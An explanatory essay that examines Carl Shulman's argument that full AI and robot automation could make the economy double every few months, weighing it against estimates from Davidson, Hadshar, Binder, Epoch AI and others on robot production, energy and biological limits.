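# Carl Shulman's economic model of explosive growth after AI automation

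## What Shulman claims and why automated labour would change growth

Researchers on AI and the economy use "explosive growth" to mean growth in output of at least 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained. Carl Shulman argues that the economy could grow even faster, doubling every few months, once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. His reason is that the number of workers would no longer depend on the number of people.

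Shulman is an independent researcher, trained in philosophy and law, who has thought about the effects of advanced AI for about 20 years. He made the case in conversation and not in a formal paper. The main sources are two long interviews: one from June 2023 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, from June 2024, in which Rob Wiblin asks the questions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

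The claim assumes full substitution, meaning that AI and robots can do every job that people can do, including management and manual work. Shulman argues that someone who grants that AI could do brilliant research, but assumes that firms would still need human managers or marketers, has changed the hypothetical, because people learn to do those jobs and the AI in question can learn whatever people can. Robots matter as much as software. Shulman expects an early stage in which AI directs people doing manual work, but if nobody could build capable robots, everyone would eventually be doing manual work for an AI system and the size of the human population would limit growth again.

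In 2024 Wiblin asked Shulman how likely it was that such a transition would at least clearly begin within the next 20 years, and Shulman said it was more likely than not. He gave no probability for any particular doubling time (the time it takes a quantity, such as output or the number of robots, to double). He made the looser claim that a self-reproducing industrial system would quite likely grow rapidly at some point, until natural resource limits stopped it.

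His timing is no longer unusual among people who forecast AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Others have also taken up the industrial side of the argument, including the physicist Damon Binder. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is about his series on it. The speed Shulman expects after full substitution is more contentious.

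### Growth rates and doubling times

People describe fast growth in either percentages or doubling times, which can make figures hard to compare. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth in one year | Output at year's end, as a multiple of the start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 14 years |
| 15% | 1.15 | 5 years |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
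| 100% | 2 | 1 year |
| 300% | 4 | 6 months |
| 1,500% | 16 | 3 months |
| 409,500% | 4,096 | 1 month |

Wiblin puts current world growth at about 5% a year (the top row). The 30% threshold used by the researcher Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI is much higher, but it still amounts to less than 0.4 doublings a year. An economy that doubles every three months doubles four times a year, which is more than ten times as fast. Even proof that AI will bring 30% growth would therefore do little to show that the economy could double in months.

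The bottom row comes from Shulman's example of a state that releases self-copying machinery into space a year before its rivals can. If the machinery doubles 12 times in that year, the leader ends up with 4,096 times as much of it. Shulman does not think such growth could last long, because limits on natural resources would end it.

### Labour as something investment can increase

Shulman expects AI to raise growth through two channels. First, cheap cognitive labour would speed up innovation by expanding the workforce developing new technology from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions or more. Second, the number of human workers would no longer limit physical industry. Today a country that keeps building factories ends up with fewer workers for each one, so each new factory adds less output. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the country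 can build more machines to staff the new factories.

Both channels have a place in the production function that economics students meet in their first course on growth:

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital. Economists often put it near one third.

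If a is one third and labour is fixed, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and doubling output takes eight times as much capital. As returns fall, people have less reason to invest. Shulman says many people will not give up consumption today for a real return of 2%, though plenty would for 100%. Capital therefore cannot drive growth for long unless technology or labour keeps up, and the human workforce grows slowly. Wiblin puts world population growth at 1% a year, and Shulman puts the maximum from ordinary human reproduction at about 4%, which would double the population in a little under 18 years.

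Now suppose that investment can increase labour, L, as it already can with machines. Doubling capital and labour together then multiplies output by 2^a · 2^(1−a) = 2. Returns no longer fall as the system expands, because investment also supplies the labour to run each new machine.

To calculate the speed of growth, let M be the value of the whole machine stock, including machines that serve as capital and those that serve as workers. If the mix of the two stays the same, output is proportional to the stock, so Y = B · M, where B is the value a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of sB − d and doubles in ln 2 / (sB − d) years.

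Suppose machines produce output worth their own cost in a year, so that B is 1, and a tenth of them wear out annually. The system doubles in about nine months if all output is reinvested, and in about 21 months if half is. To double in three months, the machines would have to earn back their cost in a little over four months with all output reinvested, or in about two months with half reinvested. Full substitution of machines for labour removes the diminishing returns, but how fast the economy grows still depends on an engineering quantity, the time the system takes to reproduce itself. Shulman estimates that time from the prices and outputs of chips, robots and solar panels.

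If technology (A) stays constant, the machine economy grows at a steady exponential rate, which Shulman calls a "regular doubling time". If innovation raises A, each dollar's worth of machines produces more, B rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. He points out that economists trying to explain why growth sped up over past centuries already rely on a similar feedback loop, in which a larger population produces more ideas and better technology supports a larger population.

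Two of the formula's omissions bear on the claim. First, it leaves out natural resources. If land and minerals are given an exponent of 0.05, taken from the other inputs, doubling all machines and labour multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. This loss is small for one doubling but accumulates over many, and the constraint could be tighter once sites or metals run short. Second, the formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of labour. If some indispensable kind of work stayed with humans, L would not be fully accumulable, and the Baumol effect could hold back overall growth, as slowly improving sectors took a rising share of spending.

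### Software feedback as the first stage

Shulman expects growth to begin with software feedback rather than robots. In this loop, AI systems do AI research and so produce more capable or cheaper AI systems. Software comes first in his account because a better algorithm can run immediately on every processor a company has, while a better chip design takes months to reach production and does not improve chips already in use.

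Shulman's account depends on how much AI contributes. He told Patel that a fax machine might raise office productivity by 0.1%, which is too little to cause explosive growth. The feedback loop becomes important when AI raises researchers' effective output by something like 50 or 100%. He estimated that the doubling time for software progress was about eight months in 2023, and thought it might shorten to four, then two, then one as the AI systems doing the research improved.

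To address the worry that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, Shulman points to data on computer chips from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period he cites, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the research effort behind those gains rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Research did get harder, but each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of computing power.

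The 18-fold increase is hard to sustain when humans do the research, but less so if the computers are the researchers. On those figures, each doubling of computing power requires about 16% more research effort than the one before, but it also doubles the number of researchers, so the next doubling would take about 58% as long. For software, Shulman assumes that each doubling needs 25 to 35% more effort than the last, but the time per doubling would still shrink by about a third.

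Taken literally, a series like that would run through infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so it has to stop somewhere. Shulman expects it to stop at the limit of what software can achieve on existing hardware. It could fail earlier, because the calculation assumes that twice as many researchers means twice the speed of research, and it ignores other research inputs, such as equipment and computing time for experiments. Shulman accepts that any input that doesn't grow as fast as the others will eventually become a bottleneck. The chip record also describes human teams improving hardware over decades. He chose it because the data were good, and he thought the ratio had since fallen somewhat.

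Davidson's 2023 model covers AI takeoff, the transition from AI that does a small part of human work to AI that does all of it. Shulman told Patel that the project "spun out of" his earlier work and that he advised on it, though he credits Davidson with carrying it through. Epoch AI hosts an interactive version in which users can enter their own values for the pace of software progress and the returns to more research. The model makes its assumptions explicit and lets people vary them, which two interviews cannot do. But because the model grew out of Shulman's work, agreement between Davidson and Shulman should not count as two independent findings.

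Davidson has since returned to the question of diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome them if AI automates AI research, but not that it will. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss how AI companies privately hold the data that would settle the question. They also consider a possible bottleneck: breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, show their benefits only at large scale, which would be a problem for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments.

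Even a very strong software loop would not by itself double the output of steel or houses. Davidson and Rose Hadshar call accelerating growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, they argue that it would start after the software stage and proceed more slowly.

### Why computers have not already sped up growth

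Computers have improved enormously for decades, but growth in rich countries has not risen with them. Wiblin raised this objection with Shulman, noting that growth has been flat or declining over the past 50 years, which is not what one would expect on the way to an explosion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest form of an automation process at least 200 years old, and ask how to reconcile that process with growth rates that stayed roughly constant over most of the twentieth century.

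Shulman replies that when a country's population doubles and investment has had time to adjust, output should at least double, because people can do everything the economy needs done. Doubling the number of computers has had a much smaller effect, because computers could do only a few of those tasks. For example, clerks were once employed to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times more of it than those clerks ever did, but the value of the work has not risen a billionfold, because extra arithmetic is worth little when the rest of the economy stays the same.

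Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about one-fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. At that rate, a millionfold increase in computing raises revenue only 16-fold. As AI comes to substitute for people across more tasks, he expects each doubling of computing to raise revenue by a full doubling or more.

Until recently there was also very little computing compared with human brains. Shulman estimates that one H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, performs about as many operations as a human brain, so adding ten million of them to a world of eight billion people increases the total by about an eighth of one per cent. Wiblin argued that machines able to do half of all tasks should still visibly raise growth. Shulman agreed that computing had been too scarce for that, and added that the software had also been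 much less efficient than it was becoming. In the earlier interview he gave another reason to expect little from partial automation, which is that in some work most of the economic gain comes only when machines are nearly as good as people. A self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, for example, saves the driver's wage but costs so much more to insure that it is close to worthless.

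This is a reasonable account of the past, and it suggests measuring the revenue gained per doubling of computing in the future. But the computer industry is a small part of the economy, so even if its revenue doubled whenever computing did, that would not mean total output doubled too. That would follow only once machines did most of the economy's work.

Current growth figures are a poor test of this account because an ordinary technology boom can raise them too. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) puts US growth in the late 1990s at roughly 5% a year and attributes about one point of that to broadband. Building a data centre also adds to GDP in the quarter when the work happens, whether or not the machines inside ever replace a worker.

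Output per hour worked is closer to what Shulman is talking about, since it rises when machines take over tasks. Slow growth in it today would be evidence mainly against the view that AI is already accelerating growth across the economy. It would be much weaker evidence against Shulman's claim, because machines have not fully replaced human labour, and his account predicts modest growth while they do only part of the work. For the same reason, slow growth would not support his claim either.

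Intermediate levels of automation may be more informative over the next few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year, which is half the threshold for explosive growth and would double output in five years. If AI did take over that much work and growth stayed near 4%, it would be hard to believe that automation raises output as readily as Shulman supposes. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect something close to that outcome. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

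## How long chips, robots and solar panels would take to reproduce themselves

Shulman starts from payback time, the time a machine needs to produce value equal to its own cost, and then adjusts for the extra expense of expanding quickly.

### Payback at today's prices

Chips would pay for themselves faster than robots or solar panels. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an H100 cost about $30,000, and supposed that with good enough software it could do work that skilled professionals are paid $100 an hour to do. At that rate, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running. He thought the price could also fall, because in 2024 it included large markups caused by a surge in demand, as well as a share of the cost of designing the chip.

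Robots take longer. In the interview with Patel, Shulman imagined a $50,000 robot replacing factory labour worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, because it would work around the clock with the skill of the best human workers. If that labour were worth $300,000 a year, the robot would pay for itself in two months. Factories can already buy industrial robots for about $50,000, but those robots lack such skills.

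The equivalent measure for energy is energy payback time, the time an energy source takes to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. Shulman puts this at under a year for the leading solar cells, and at about two-thirds of a year for thin-film cells in equatorial deserts. He extrapolates to a doubling time of about one month. Solar panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he thinks heavy AI research could bring roughly another tenfold improvement.

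The one-month figure is the most speculative of the three. Prices can fall through cheaper labour or larger factories without any saving in energy. Better conversion of sunlight could not provide a tenfold gain, since panels already capture tens of per cent of the energy and Shulman puts the extreme theoretical limit at about 77%. Most of the improvement would have to come from using much less energy to make each panel.

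### The extra cost of building quickly

A robot's price normally includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner writes the factory off over ten years, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of that cost. To double in one year, an industry has to build a second factory out of that year's output. Shulman therefore multiplies the capital cost of each robot by about ten.

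Chips need a similar correction. Shulman notes that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, so it could not have paid for its factories out of one year's sales without raising prices. But buyers could afford a large increase, because an H100 earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in about four months even at ten times the price.

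For robots, Shulman expects savings to offset the higher capital cost. AI would replace the human thinking involved in making robots, production would be far larger, and technology would improve. He suggests these changes could cut costs at least tenfold, to perhaps $5,000 per robot before the correction for speed. He concludes the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and then in months. He gave these round numbers in conversation, without breaking down the cost of making a robot.

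The correction is also larger when the industry grows faster. Davidson and Hadshar calculate it as the write-off period divided by the doubling time, so for a factory written off over ten years, the factory cost per robot is multiplied by 10 if the industry doubles in a year and by 40 if it doubles in three months.

Suppose the factory accounts for $10,000 of a robot's $50,000 price, and the robot does $300,000 of work a year. If the industry doubled every two months, factories alone would cost $600,000 per robot, far more than the robot could earn in that time. The robot's payback time equals the industry's doubling time at about eight months. If every cost then fell tenfold, the two would be equal at a little over two months. The doubling time shortens by a factor of only about 3.4 because faster growth pushes the factory cost per robot back up.

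Spending more also doesn't always speed up production, and Wiblin pointed out that chip factories take years to build. Shulman replied that chip companies expand cautiously because demand might collapse, and that they struggle to find and train enough skilled staff. Very high returns would make companies less cautious, and abundant AI engineers would remove the staff shortage. He also expects companies to run every stage of the supply chain day and night, and to choose designs they can build quickly even if those are less efficient over ten years.

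As a precedent, Shulman says that some makers of complex products have expanded by 30 or 50% a year for many years. But even 50% a year means doubling only every 1.7 years, so these examples don't show that chip production could double in months.

### Why payback is not the same as reproduction

The chip and robot figures value the machines' work at today's wages, which would not last if such machines became common. If AI pushed the price of skilled work down from $100 an hour to $1, a $30,000 chip would need almost three and a half years to earn back its price. The price of a chip would probably fall too, as the labour behind it became cheaper. Payback time in dollars can therefore change a great deal even if factories still make chips and robots as fast as before.

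When Patel remarked that the robot calculation was about financial return, Shulman agreed and said the physical return would diverge from it. He then set wages aside and asked whether the machines could produce enough to replace themselves, counting raw materials, robot time and factories.

Shulman is right to estimate that quantity, but his figures for it are still dollar costs, adjusted up or down by factors of ten. He doesn't add up, in either interview, the machine time, materials and months of construction needed for one robot and its share of the mines, power stations and factories used to produce it. Short payback times do show that investors would have a very strong reason to expand production and would pay far more than today's prices to do it sooner.

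### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate the physical rate more directly in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note Forethought published in May 2025. They assume cheap, abundant AI running today's physical technology. Their two methods both give an initial doubling time of about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories and equipment. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. After also allowing for the time needed to build complex factories, they conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

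The note gives both manufacturing figures in billions, which must be a mistake. Official data in CEIC's *Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets* show $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022 for the accommodation industry alone, and CEIC's *Net Stock of Fixed Assets and Consumer Durable Goods* shows $66.4 trillion for the whole private sector. The error does not affect the ratio.

A more serious limitation is that manufacturers make food and medicine as well as machinery, and they would have to convert factories to make more machinery. Manufacturers also buy ore, power and transport from other industries, whose capital would have to double too.

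The second method is a more detailed version of Shulman's robot calculation. Davidson and Hadshar start with a US labourer earning $40,000 a year and assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it runs day and night and matches highly productive workers. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years because the industry would have to build new factories, much faster than usual, rather than rent space in old ones. Removing the cost of human thinking shortens the estimate to about a year or less. They give this method less weight, and it also has the problem with today's wages.

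Their main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, they note that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the time robots take to reproduce themselves to fall from years to months through a learning curve, the regular fall in a product's cost as cumulative production rises. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same effort produces twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. From data on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The figure is three for the economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier.

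Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot stock, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the three after that take 0.75 years. By year 4.5, there are 64 times as many robots as at the start, and their number is doubling every three months. The table shows how long it takes to reach that speed under other assumptions, with the growth in the number of robots in brackets.

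| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes one year | First doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years (4-fold) | 3.5 years (8-fold) |
| 3 | 4.5 years (64-fold) | 10.5 years (512-fold) |
| 5 | 7.5 years (1,024-fold) | 17.5 years (32,768-fold) |

A robot population that doubles every year would already be growing much faster than the 30% threshold, but in most of these cases it takes several more years for the doubling time to fall to three months. Davidson and Hadshar warn that it could take even longer if the cost of factories or infrastructure falls more slowly than the cost of robots.

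### From car plants to robot plants

Before robots can build more robots, people have to build the first large batch, and Shulman expects AI to direct their work. A worker new to a trade could wear a headset and a smartphone while an AI system watched and explained each movement. He suggests that hand movements make up perhaps 10% of work today, so moving office workers into manual jobs could increase the supply of manual labor about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold through the combination of more productive workers, better-run firms and more people doing manual work.

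Shulman would use this workforce to convert the car industry, which makes more than 60 million cars a year, to making robots. He calculates that the same mass would be enough for about a billion human-sized robots. (At 1.5 tonnes per car, that is about 90 kilograms per robot.) He points out that American industry took several years to switch to military production in the Second World War. He thinks that with AI's help, robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year.

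Weight may be a poor guide to how many robots a car plant can make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares factories by floor space instead. It estimates that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. On that basis, a car industry converted to making robots would produce around 55 million a year, about one-eighteenth of Shulman's figure. Even this may be too high, because the estimate for humanoids comes from one company's production target, reduced by 40%, and its factory currently makes less than a tenth of that number. AI might redesign the plants to produce far more, but Shulman's calculation does not show how.

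The industry also still makes very few robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but mostly to meet demand for research and marketing. Reaching a billion a year would take about 16 more doublings, or eight years at that pace.

Among parts, reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, limit robot production the most. The humanoid in the estimate needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could expand reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are already plentiful.

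According to the report, building a new factory takes six to nine months in China for an urgent project and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing US car plant can take only six to ten months. In wartime, production has grown very quickly once factories were ready. US tank output reached a growth rate of 4.47-fold a year, doubling in under six months, and fighter aircraft output doubled in about eight months. But these were individual products that drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy, so they don't show that a whole economy could double that fast.

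Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They think that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

These ranges apply to an industry run by human managers, engineers and workers. Denain and Rivière leave out robots building robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves. They therefore estimate how quickly people could produce the first generation of capable robots, not how fast an automated industry could reproduce itself. Their ranges still make Shulman's conversion in under a year look very hard without large gains from AI direction, since even 10 million robots a year is 1% of his billion.

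Building times also matter in the later stage. If a factory takes six months to build, the industry can double every three months only if each existing factory equips three new ones every six months. Each factory would have to produce three times the value of its own capital in that time. At the 2022 rate, US manufacturers would need about six years to do this.

### What AI-controlled robots can do now

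All these estimates assume robots with human-level skill. In 2024, Shulman said a lack of good control software was a major limit on robotics, and that limit has eased quickly in the past few months. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart correctly every time. But all the models tested did poorly at some ordinary chores. In 90 attempts they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and they loaded no laundry.

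Tests on physical robots show similar progress. The robotics company XDOF tried AI models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt.

Robots can be more reliable at narrow factory jobs. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted metal brackets with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Without the speed, we cannot work out how much human labour the robot could replace.

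Speed and cost are still obstacles elsewhere. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that robots remain slow, although the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of benchmark tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. If recent progress continues, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, at about $12 per task. A labourer earning $40,000 a year makes $12 in about 36 minutes, so the robot would save money only on tasks that take a person longer.

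## What biology and energy limits say about the speed and size of growth

Factory data and robot prices suggest that an automated industry would at first double in about a year. Shulman thinks machines could eventually double much faster, and he cites as evidence that some living things build complete copies of themselves within hours.

### Organisms that double in days

The table gives doubling times in good conditions, mostly from Shulman's interviews with Patel and 80,000 Hours.

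| Organism | Doubling time | Doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria, with plentiful food | 20 minutes | 26,000 |
| Cyanobacteria, living on sunlight | 12 hours | 730 |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | about 2 days | 180 |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | 120 to 365 |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 9 |
| Humans | 18 years | 0.06 |

Cyanobacteria and duckweed collect their own energy from sunlight. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and every new fly has legs, wings and a small brain. Matter can therefore form solar collectors, moving bodies and computing hardware within days, so physics does not rule out growth that fast.

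Davidson and Hadshar use similar evidence in their Forethought note to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. They set bacteria aside as too simple, because an industrial system has to make the machines that make everything else in a modern economy. Fruit flies are a closer comparison because they have brains and act on what they sense. Rats are a more cautious comparison because they are stronger and cleverer.

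Animal populations suggest a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on the speed of growth, though they don't prove it, since a fly population that doubles in a day does not rule out faster growth. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, derive a minimum doubling time for chemical self-replicators from physical constants, but factories would presumably reach other limits long before that one.

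### Where the analogy is weak

Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy full of complicated goods might take years to double. The pattern is real. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted 126 species and found that replication time rises with the fourth root of body mass:

t ≈ 206 days × M^(1/4), with M in kilograms

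An organism 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to reproduce. A 90-kilogram robot that followed the same pattern would need about 21 months to copy itself.

Freitas and Merkle leave open whether this law applies to machines. They plot a few proposed machines, including a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s. Its designers expected it to copy itself in a year, while the formula gives ten years. The factory still sits close to the line on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but a tenfold error is too large to distinguish months from years. Freitas and Merkle expect that machines a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanotechnology.

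Size alone may not be the main obstacle to fast doubling. A pond full of duckweed can weigh far more than a rat and still double sooner, because each plant copies itself independently. A factory can't copy itself independently, because its suppliers have to double too.

Shulman told Wiblin that large animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food. Given unlimited feed, chickens bred for size grow larger than wild adults within six weeks. A large body can therefore grow quickly, but other people build the farm and grow the feed for the chickens, whereas an industrial system would have to supply its own. Shulman similarly told Patel that bacteria reach their fastest growth rates only in ideal conditions, and that the equipment that creates those conditions could take longer to reproduce than the bacteria do.

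His stronger reply is that humans take many years to reproduce partly because each child has to learn everything afresh, while a company can train an AI system once and copy it onto every new computer. Copying avoids much of the delay that humans face, but it doesn't make the computers any faster to build.

The need to copy AIs also weakens the fruit-fly example. Shulman told Patel that brains grow with random connections and have no port for loading data, so nobody could copy an existing AI into one. AIs can be copied onto chips because manufacturers make chips with extreme precision, and organisms provide no evidence that hardware this precise can be made in days.

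Organisms don't sustain their fastest growth for long. Cyanobacteria that double twice a day would soon fill the oceans if they kept going, but most of the open ocean has little life because nutrients sink. Shulman estimates that plants and other photosynthetic organisms store energy at only about 10^14 watts, roughly a two-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. He argues that industry can do better because people can organise large projects, such as pumping nutrients to the ocean surface or water into deserts. That is a good reason to expect industry to spread further than plants have, but it doesn't show how quickly it would spread.

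### How fast a power system could copy itself

Engineering estimates are a more direct test. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he finds that energy is the industry that would hold growth back most. In his model, the economy could double in about seven months at best, assuming today's technology, factories running at emergency rates and all output reinvested. If solar panels replaced fossil fuels, this would rise to about 17 months, because today's solar power systems take so long to make up for what goes into them.

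Binder then designs a solar grid for fast copying. The panels are thin plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground, and they last one year instead of 25. With iron-air batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After including the factories and the time needed to process materials and build plants, he estimates that the system could double about every 16 days. His other versions double in nine to 23 days.

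This supports Shulman's rough guess that energy supply could double in a month, although the design needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It does not show that the rest of the economy could grow that fast. In the model of today's economy, even free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder also thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy because they have longer supply chains, but he has no comparable estimate for them. He points out that algae double in hours but cannot generate electricity or hold up a large structure. It remains unproved that a whole industrial system could approach biological speeds.

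### Steps that take a fixed time

Some processes, such as pregnancy, take a set amount of time no matter how many machines or workers are added. Shulman treats human reproduction as a precedent for this kind of limit. Population could easily keep pace when technology took a thousand years to double, but the 4% ceiling on human population growth began to matter once technology doubled every 20 years. An industrial equivalent might be a crystal that has to grow or a metal part that has to cool. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he had not found a good industrial example and invited people to suggest some.

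In a growing economy, a delay acts like an extra cost, because the inputs must come from an earlier, smaller economy. If output doubles every three months, a step that takes one month makes its inputs about 26% more expensive relative to output. A three-month step doubles their cost, and a one-year step multiplies it by 16. The economy can therefore absorb long delays for cheap parts, but not for a large share of its inputs.

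In Binder's solar grid, refining copper and nickel takes about a week, because the metal forms unwanted branches if it builds up too fast, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy that goes into the system. Silicon carbide crystals, which manufacturers would normally use in the power converters, grow too slowly, so Binder uses ordinary silicon instead. This is the kind of substitution Wiblin suggested in the interview, and its drawback is modest: the converter core is 2.7 times as heavy. Advanced chips are a harder case, since even Shulman expects new designs to take months to reach production.

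Experiments could also cause delays. Shulman accepts that nobody can hurry an 80-year study of how human brains develop. In chemistry and materials science, he expects AI to run many experiments in parallel, day and night, and to replace some with simulations, as the AI system AlphaFold did by predicting protein shapes.

Durability is harder to test in parallel. Binder's batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Running a thousand tests at once would not show any sooner how it holds up after a year, though harsher conditions might. Misjudging the catalyst's durability would do little harm, because simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%. Other industries may not have such a fallback.

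### How much energy Earth could supply

However fast machines multiply, they eventually run short of energy, space or materials. Shulman estimates the energy limit from sunlight. About 2 × 10^17 watts reach the top of the atmosphere, and he supposes that people could use 5 or 10% of it. At 5%, shared among eight billion people:

2 × 10^17 W × 0.05 = 10^16 W

10^16 W ÷ 8 billion people = 1.25 million W per person

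A human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100. Shulman rounds the budget down to a million watts, enough to run either 50,000 computers with the brain's abilities and efficiency or 10,000 robots with the body's.

He then values the computers' work at $100 an hour. A computer running all 8,760 hours of the year would do $876,000 of work, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion. Shulman says "more than $50 billion", which fits the unrounded budget of 1.25 million watts. That would run 62,500 computers, which would do about $55 billion of work a year. These figures estimate the amount of labour and don't forecast income, because today's wages would not last.

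The calculation also depends on computers becoming as efficient as brains. An H100, the chip Shulman compares to a brain, draws up to 700 watts, so each person's share of the power would run only about 1,800 of them.

Collecting so much energy would be difficult too. Binder estimates that his panels would deliver about 6 × 10^15 watts if they covered all the land on Earth, which is 60% of Shulman's total. The rest would have to come from better panels, nuclear power or panels floating at sea, where Shulman notes that much of the sunlight falls. Materials would become a problem earlier, because Binder's design would use up current reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world power. Producers could extract iodine from seawater, and he thinks engineers could design cells without caesium, but if power doubled every three months, they would have about a year to make both changes.

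Nuclear power could avoid the shortage of sunlit land, but it would be limited by waste heat, which Shulman considers the most basic limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose more heat to space only by becoming warmer. Spread over the planet's surface, 10^16 watts from nuclear plants would add about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, so Shulman's budget is more plausible for solar power than for nuclear.

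### How soon growth would reach the limit

Shulman puts current energy use on the scale of 10^13 watts, so the limit is about a thousand times higher, or only ten doublings away. The table shows how long those doublings would take and how much an economy would grow during a one-year lead over its rivals.

| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise in energy use | Growth during a one-year lead |
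|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2-fold |
| 2.6 years (30% a year) | 26 years | 1.3-fold |

If the economy doubled every three months, the period of very fast growth in energy use on Earth would be shorter than most governments' terms in office. Output could keep rising afterwards if machines did more with each unit of energy.

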